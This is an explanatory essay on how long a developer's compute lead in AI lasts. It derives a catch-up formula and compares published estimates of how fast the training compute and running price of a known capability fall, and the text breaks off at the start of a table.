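# How long a compute lead in AI can last when known capabilities keep getting cheaper to reach

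## What a compute lead is, and the arithmetic of catching up

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train a model by using software to adjust billions of numerical parameters repeatedly until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. More training compute generally yields a more capable model, so developers have used more of it over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year.

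The cost of matching a known result, by contrast, falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A developer with far more computing power than its rivals can reach a capability first, but the cost of following it drops every year. How long does that developer remain the only one with the capability? The answer matters to the developer, which wants to earn back its spending, and to governments. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences against a harmful capability depend on how much time passes between a big spender discovering it and malicious or irresponsible actors getting it.

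### Which compute to count

A compute lead is the ratio of one developer's computing power to a rival's, and it can change a good deal depending on whether countries or individual companies are compared. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had five times China's compute but expected China to be only three to six months behind. It reasoned that AI prowess depends on the compute in a single project, and that both countries spread their chips over many companies. By its estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. Google therefore had about 15 times DeepSeek's compute, a ratio three times as large as the one between the countries.

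*Chinese AI Will Match America's*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that even American firms use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with less compute in total can still build a competitive model. The shortage is a bigger problem for serving customers at scale.

Suppose a leader owns 16 times as many chips as a follower but uses only an eighth of them for its largest training run, while the follower uses half of its own. The leader's run is then only four times as large. This ratio between single runs is the right one for comparing which models each can train, so the calculations below use it. The ratio of total chips matters for other work, such as experiments and serving users.

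### Effective compute

Counting operations doesn't capture how much more each operation achieves in 2026 than in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this improvement by calculating how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

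AlexNet's accuracy served as a fixed capability level, meaning a set score on a benchmark or index. Language models rarely get exactly the same score, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups them into narrow bands of capability. It then fits a line through later models that reached the same band with less compute.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, both measured relative to a base year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency rose 25-fold, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. This means that someone using 2012 methods in 2018, with more data and some tuning but no other improvements, would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 training run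 to get the same capabilities. Nobody tested this, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

### Three causes of falling cost

Cheaper hardware is the most familiar reason that known capabilities get cheaper to reach. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in the price performance of machine-learning chips about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. They treat performance as a function of operations, and operations as a function of dollars spent. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield, and both improve over time. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation without changing the number of operations a model needs.

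Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. People usually call this algorithmic progress, though most of the gain may come from better training data, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

The remaining cause is learning from the leader. Once a capability exists, rivals know that it is possible, can read whatever the leader publishes, and can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation fits awkwardly into the idea of effective compute. Distillation shortens a lead by letting a follower reach an existing level of capability with less compute. It does not move the frontier, because a developer that already runs the largest models has no stronger model to copy and so cannot use distillation to reach a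 higher level with the same compute.

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the smallest amount of training compute known to reach a fixed capability level falls in a year. It combines the effects of better algorithms, better data and learning from the leader. It excludes changes in hardware prices because compute is measured in operations, not dollars.

### The gap formula

Let the leader train a model today with C operations, and let the follower afford C/R operations for its own largest run. Both use the same methods, so the follower's effective compute is R times smaller. Now let that effective compute grow by a factor G every year, from more chips, better methods or both. After t years it equals (C/R) × G^t. The follower matches the leader's original run when this reaches C:

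(C/R) × G^t = C, hence G^t = R, hence **t = ln R / ln G**

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calculates the follower's progress in the same way, for a developer on a fixed budget. It multiplies algorithmic gains of 2.8-fold a year by hardware gains and compounds the product.

The following examples use R = 16, one estimate of the American compute advantage over China. They illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. If the follower never adds a chip and software improves threefold a year, G is 3 and the gap is about 30 months. If the follower's budget instead stays flat in dollars, cheaper hardware raises G to about 4.2 and the gap shrinks to 23 months.

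A follower that keeps adding compute catches up much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the yearly growth of training compute at 4.5-fold and that of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold, for a combined growth of roughly 13-fold a year. If the follower adds compute as fast as the field's largest runs do, the gap is 13 months. That is hard for a company that cannot buy the best chips.

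*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of 3 to 60 for G, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If the follower buys no more compute, the lead would last eight months at G = 60 and two and a half years at G = 3.

| Leader's run is larger by (R) | Months at G = 3 | Months at G = 13 | Months at G = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 times | 30 | 13 | 8 |
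| 256 times | 61 | 26 | 16 |

The length of a lead grows with the logarithm of R, so adding chips extends it slowly. Doubling R adds 7.6 months at G = 3, but only 3.2 months at G = 13 and two months at G = 60. To double the length of its lead, the leader has to square R, from 16 to 256. For the same reason, a twofold error in R shifts the answer by only a few months, and most of the uncertainty comes from G.

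### Where the formula goes wrong

The derivation assumes that every developer gets new algorithms at the same time, that an improvement helps a small run as much as a large one, and that effective compute alone determines capability. Each assumption is false to some degree, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note. The Epoch AI essay calls the assumption that software quality is equal across developers "clearly false", though an earlier paper by the same writer had relied on it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro,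 a broad exam-style benchmark, among training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field raised effective compute 7.5-fold over the period. Differences between developers were larger, with some getting up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

If the leader's private methods are S times as efficient as the follower's, R in the formula becomes R × S. With R = 16, S = 4 and G = 13, the gap grows from 13 months to 19. But S can also be less than one. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft was the most efficient developer, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, and they found the largest differences among smaller models. Their measure also counts the use of teacher models as part of a developer's skill, so some of the "secret sauce" may be distillation from another developer's models.

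It also seems doubtful that new algorithms help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that larger developers gain more from them. Its main example is the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for large models, a follower working at a sixteenth of the leader's scale has a smaller G, and the lead lasts longer than the formula gives. However, the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but its size at the frontier is unknown.

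Effective compute nearly determines capability among frontier models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to training compute. The link is weaker among less capable models. Even after the study adjusted for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A follower can therefore do better than the formula predicts with one unusually good model, or do much worse. The study also calculates compute from model size and the amount of training data, so its findings apply less well to recent models that owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success.

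Assuming a constant G is another simplification, and a doubtful one because the follower can learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining distance D each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δD/a) months. Diffusion weakens as the distance shrinks, so the follower relies increasingly on its own research. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If that follower had the leader's compute, it would need 4.4 months.

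Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an input, so it isn't evidence about real developers. He derives from it that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The shape of the curve is more useful, because it implies that a very high G, observed among developers far behind the frontier, probably overstates how fast anyone closes the final few months.

### Losing a monopoly without losing the lead

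The formula limits how long any one capability stays exclusive to the leader, but the leader can stay ahead because it keeps advancing too. If both developers' effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the ratio between them stays at 16. The follower reaches each capability 13 months after the leader, which by then has something better. Pilz and colleagues observe that the efficiency gain that puts last year's best model within a smaller budget often improves this year's best model as well.

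To catch a leader that is still growing, the follower has to grow faster, and the time it needs is ln R divided by ln(G of the follower / G of the leader). If the follower grows 20-fold a year and the leader 13-fold, the follower reaches today's best capability in 11 months but needs more than six years to catch the leader. Much confusion about whether a rival "has caught up" comes from mixing up these two times.

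### Looking back and looking forward

The capability gap is a backward-looking measure of how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The formula covers both, but G is the leader's past growth for the backward-looking gap and the follower's future growth for the forward-looking one. The two gaps are equal only when those rates are equal. With R = 16, if the leader has been growing 13-fold a year and the follower keeps growing threefold a year, the backward-looking gap is 13 months and the forward-looking gap is 30 months.

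Most published figures measure past gaps, because that requires no forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It measures these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

The two measures can differ by months, as they do for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) places it on the ECI between two earlier American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which makes it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines through each country's best models put the gap at six months. The essay measures the forward-looking gap from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched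 Claude Mythos Preview. It projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that launch on Moonshot's own trend, or 11 months after it on the trend of the best Chinese models.

Both scores behind that projection are uncertain. Kimi K3's was preliminary, and the essay's score for Mythos Preview had to be converted from Anthropic's own index. The choice of index matters at least as much. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark scores that leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind.

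Release dates also distort the gap between finished models unless both developers hold their models back equally long. If the leader waits six weeks and the follower releases at once, a true gap of five months looks like three and a half, and only the leader can use its model during those six weeks. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* still counts from the launch, because nobody outside the companies knows the internal dates of the other models, and the February version may not have been final.

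## How fast the training compute for a known capability falls

Estimates relevant to the catch-up rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Under the gap formula, a follower that adds no compute and whose training run is a sixteenth the size of the leader's would trail by eight months to six years.

### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Their target was clear but narrow, because it was a single accuracy score on one collection of photographs.

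Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold reduction each year, and a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

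A threefold fall each year became the standard estimate, but it is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, recalculated on newer data. The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good software, which Ho now rejects. Developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth in efficiency might therefore be as much as nine times slower.

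### A line through the cheapest models

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a far higher estimate in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training as well as pre-training.

Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI had rated "confident" or "likely", and corrected a few entries he believed were wrong. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index and treated each one as a fixed capability level.

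For each score threshold, Scher selected the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then plotted the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1.2 means that the compute requirement fell by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold (10^1.2).

The table gives nine of Scher's thirteen thresholds. To test how much each line depended on any single model, he removed the models on it one at a time, each time reselecting which models belonged on the line and refitting it. The last column converts his results into yearly factors.

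| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 50 to 318 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
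| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 208,000 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2-fold | – |

The median slope across the thresholds is 16-fold a year, so the compute requirement halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, using weights he calls subjective. He gave more weight to thresholds with many models on the line and none to those at 50 and above. The weighted mean is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, with a halving time of two months.

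The estimate that the compute needed for a score of 45 falls 30,000-fold a year is implausible. xAI's Grok 3, trained with a great deal of compute, reached that score first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Scher points out that the field did not gain an order of magnitude in efficiency in that week. Dropping that threshold and keeping the other weights the same lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to 25-fold but hardly moves the median, so the median is the better summary of his data.

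As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. He estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as much, and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall more than 40-fold a year. But this is only one pair, and he chose both models partly because they were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

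Scher's forecast for the following year is more cautious than either summary of the data. Taking other research into account, he expects a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

### Objections and reruns

A commenter on the post argued that the result came from two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as cases where compute made up for poor methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

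The commenter also suggested reporting one rate for catching up with inefficient developers and another for catching up with efficient ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A given compute lead lasts less time if the leader wasted much of its compute than if it trained efficiently, because a follower that trains its model competently doesn't have to match the wasted operations to reach the same capability.

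The same commenter thought the spread of the slopes showed the method was unreliable. When Scher kept only the models with "confident" compute estimates, the yearly falls in compute ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to distrust any exact number, but that even the low results were mostly above the threefold a year he had previously believed. That seems a fair defence of the claim that catch-up is fast, but it gives much less support to any particular figure between 10 and 60.

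Errors in the compute estimates can also make the estimated declines too steep. The method uses the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each capability level, so underestimates set the trend and overestimates usually drop out. Early versions of the analysis gave a decline of about 200-fold a year because the entries for a couple of models were wrong. Even without large errors, the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall as more models come out.

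The lines for the lowest thresholds probably start at too much compute and fall too steeply. OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first model in the data at each threshold from 5 to 20. Weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest thresholds already, but the database lacked either their compute or their scores.

Closed models are missing too, because their developers don't publish training compute. Leaving out an early model can make the measured fall too steep. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, so including it would have flattened that line. The commenter expected missing models usually to have the opposite effect and hide some of the real progress, as can happen when a late, efficient model is left out.

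Scher accepted that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves and that test questions leak into training data over time, but he had no estimate of the effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives some idea of its size. It estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published results and once from benchmarks that none of them had reported. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. On the paper's scale, 0.12 units corresponds to about a twofold difference in training compute. If training for the tests had raised later models' estimates by the full 0.12 units and earlier models' estimates not at all, a measured 16-fold fall in training compute over one year would shrink to eightfold.

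Reasoning models are harder to account for because they work through a question at length before answering, which improves their scores without more pre-training but makes them more expensive to run. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning effort. In his Qwen comparison, running the whole index cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one, so a higher running cost offset some of the saving in training.

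He replied that running costs are small in absolute terms for the dangers he has in mind. In one study, language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, which would deter few attackers. The commenter answered that today's models are far from being able to cause a catastrophe, and that running costs matter for ordinary economic tasks. Both are partly right about how long a lead lasts. A rival can ignore running costs if it only needs to show it has the capability, but not if it wants to sell it to millions of users.

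The switch to reasoning also happened only once. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Scher's trend line for a score of 30 covers less than nine months, during which the compute required falls about sevenfold. If reasoning training arrived during that period, it could account for the whole fall. Scher compared the switch to the arrival of the transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress, and he is right that it belongs in the historical rate. But a forecast that extends the same slope assumes an equally large advance every year.

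### A forecast that the index has outgrown

Scher also predicted how much training compute a score of 65 would take a year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20th of the DeepSeek figure. The commenter who had criticised the method forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13th of the DeepSeek figure, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

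The date has passed, but the question can't be settled from current scores because the index has changed. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 in September 2026. Late that month the highest score was 58, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than DeepSeek's of a year earlier. No model has reached 65 on the current index. Checking the forecasts would require running the 2025 version on efficient models from 2026 and estimating how much compute each took.

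Even a clean result would probably not have settled the argument, because the two forecasts are so close. Scher had expected his critic to predict much slower progress and was surprised that they nearly agreed. The critic added that this target would overstate what he regards as true catch-up progress. Both thought threefold a year was too low, and they disagreed mostly about how much a noisy method should change anyone's mind.

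### Separating better methods from more compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different route to a lower central figure. Its researchers first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models, an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The paper estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer had trained with the same methods, then used that estimate to calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose 0.297 units a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

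The estimate of k rests on 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The compute needed falls fivefold a year if k is estimated from the original Llama models, fourfold if it is estimated from Llama 2, and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1. Extra compute improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so under the equation better methods account for more of the field's improvement. The researchers couldn't explain why that family differed. With statistical uncertainty included, their range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

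Other ways of fitting the same kind of data change the result about as much. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from the Llama families, gave a yearly fall of 2.7-fold. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave a yearly fall of 20-fold.

In an appendix, the paper also fits lines through bands of capability, nearly the same method as MIRI's, and finds a median fall of 10-fold a year, with a range of twofold to 400-fold. The researchers considered this less reliable than their main approach and used it only as a check. Scher objects that it draws on more models than the 12 behind the main estimate, but a larger total doesn't necessarily put more points on each line. The researchers doubt the method because lines can rest on too few points, the same problem that produced his 30,000-fold result. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5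 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

The sixfold and 16-fold estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The main Rosetta Stone estimate measures how much improved methods help developers at the frontier, so it leaves out models that could be identified as distilled from stronger ones. Scher measures the catch-up rate itself, which includes whatever a follower learns from existing models. Including distilled models made little difference to the Rosetta Stone estimate, which went from sixfold to fivefold, perhaps because developers so rarely disclose distillation that some distilled models were never excluded.

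Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute, is that the compute needed for a known capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is similar to Scher's estimate of 20-fold and his critic's of 13-fold. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be 11 to 14 months behind. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three relied on largely the same public models and on Epoch AI's estimates of those models' training compute.

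Developers have better data about their own training runs but publish little of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was running at about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that some of this may be double counting. A company that buys more chips often has to improve its software just to keep them as busy as before. Counting that work as algorithmic progress and then multiplying by the growth in compute counts the same gain twice. Its writer admits to having no experience training language models, so the argument gives a reason to ask what Amodei's figure includes but does not correct it.

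### Innovations that pay off at scale

All of these estimates describe progress as a single factor that applies to everyone. That is true of compute-independent innovations, which save the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Other innovations are compute-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion as the run grows. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) suggested that the move from LSTMs to transformers was compute-dependent, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tested the idea.

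The MIT researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with fewer than 30 million parameters. For each type, they measured how fast prediction error fell with training compute, after subtracting the error that no model can remove. The remaining error was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, so the transformer's advantage becomes about 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in its training compute.

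Most of the other changes they tested showed no such pattern. They built an older transformer by undoing four later improvements, including changes to the activation function and to how the network encodes word order. As compute increased, its error fell almost as fast as the modern version's. Most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined saving was smaller than the product of the individual savings.

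Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Switching to transformers contributed 352-fold. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers expand a model and its training data in equal proportion, contributed another 3.7-fold. The earlier rule put more of the extra compute into the size of the model, which lost little efficiency in small runs but more in large ones. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Measured in logarithms, so that the shares add up, the two compute-dependent innovations, transformers and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the gain.

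The total is sensitive to the measured difference between the two exponents. If that difference is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The 88% share is also an extrapolation, though the same two innovations accounted for more than half of the total throughout that range. The total excludes gains from better data because the researchers considered the published estimates too uncertain.

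### What a follower with little compute gains

Suppose an innovation gives the leader the equivalent of nine times its compute, and that its benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's did. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute gains only about threefold from adopting it. The follower then needs another fivefold improvement to match the model the leader had before the innovation, which takes 18 months at a catch-up rate of threefold a year. If it had gained the full ninefold, it would have needed only a 1.8-fold improvement, which takes six months.

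Once the follower has adopted such an innovation, it gains nothing more from it unless it enlarges its runs, while the leader keeps gaining because its runs grow every year. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort a measured rate, using the example of a developer that keeps one type of transformer while its compute grows about fourfold a year. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the threefold yearly improvement in Ho and colleagues' historical study may therefore reflect larger runs, and a follower with a fixed budget can't count on that part.

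Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, draws the same conclusion more cautiously. Its August 2026 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the role of these innovations as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future rates.

By a rough calculation, a developer that adopted transformers in 2017 and never enlarged its training runs would have gained only the 2.6-fold improvement that does not depend on compute by 2023, or 17% a year. At that pace, making up a 16-fold compute deficit would take 17 years. But the 2.6-fold figure excludes improvements in data and in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into units for the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite rough estimates of up to threefold for datasets and 1.7-fold for tokenizers. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1.5-fold a year, which is probably too high because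 combined gains tend to be smaller than the product.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han reported a similar figure. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Updating only the data improved it 12-fold, and updating only the recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

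Patel and Han trained the models themselves, so they knew the compute exactly and could separate the two causes, but this limited them to small models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took several hundred thousand times as much compute as their largest runs, so their experiments were unlikely to detect innovations that help only large models. They also left out post-training and synthetic data, which is training text that other models write. Their result is best read as the progress a small developer can make with public methods and no help from a stronger model.

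A comparison with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, suggests the same pace as the AlexNet study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay's rough breakdown attributes sixfold to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to fuller use of the chips and eightfold to better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Nobody measured the individual factors, and a different split would change this estimate.

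The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found across the field also belongs near the low end, at 2.3-fold a year.

### Why the slow and fast estimates can both hold

The slow figures describe what public methods alone achieve, mostly in small models, whereas Scher's describe the best results anyone achieved by any means available in 2024 and 2025. Those means included reasoning training, private data and the outputs of stronger models. Scale is also less of a problem for his thresholds than for the historical studies, because he looked at models that had actually reached a given score with less compute and did not have to infer how an old design would have performed in a larger run.

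The catch-up rate therefore depends on the follower's circumstances. A well-funded company that can study the leader's products and train on their outputs may cut the compute needed to reach a known capability by a factor of ten or more each year. A developer limited to small runs and published recipes might halve it each year, and would then need four years to make up a 16-fold deficit.

Which of the two a developer resembles may depend on data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of the measured gains, although he saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han's result supports him for small models, but they suspect that careful data selection matters less in large ones, which have the capacity to absorb lower-quality text.

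Anyone can download the text collections in their experiment for free. The leading companies now also pay for training material that isn't freely available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments they use for reinforcement learning. A follower has to buy its own or obtain similar training material from the leader's model.

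Compute also affects who finds new methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation which transforms large models can look unremarkable in a small test. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer without the chips for large tests can't easily tell which methods will work at large scale, so it depends on the leader to find out and on the results becoming public.

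## How fast the price of running a known capability falls

A model that took little compute to train can still be expensive to use, as Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models showed. How widely a capability spreads depends on what it costs both to train a model and to run it.

Developers mostly sell access to their models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. They charge for the tokens a customer sends and, at a higher rate, for the tokens the model writes, including any reasoning before the final answer. Customers care about the cost of the answer, which depends on how many tokens the model needs to produce it.

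Besides using better algorithms, a provider can lower the price of running a known capability by buying cheaper chips, replacing a large model with a smaller one that does as well, or accepting a lower profit margin when a competitor appears. The price is therefore a poor guide to what a follower must spend to build the capability, though it does indicate who can afford to use it.

### Pricing a whole benchmark run

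In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run entire benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They took token prices from archived Artificial Analysis web pages, using the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI.

The study covers three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology; a mock version of the AIME, which tests competition mathematics; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems to fix. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models. There are more prices than models because a model was counted again when its price changed.

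For their main estimate, the researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would never choose it. They then fitted this equation to the remaining models on each benchmark:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how quickly the price falls for models with the same score.

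The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold). On the mock AIME it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3-fold to 26-fold). The paper summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The estimated fall on SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on only 13 data points and its confidence interval includes a price rise.

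Prices fell much faster for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones. When the researchers divided the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

### How much of the fall is due to algorithms

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues first looked only at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can offer such a model, so providers can't charge much more than it costs to run. A fall in their prices should therefore mostly reflect cheaper computation rather than shrinking margins. They then removed the effect of hardware, assuming that hardware of the same performance gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43.

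| Yearly fall in price for a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
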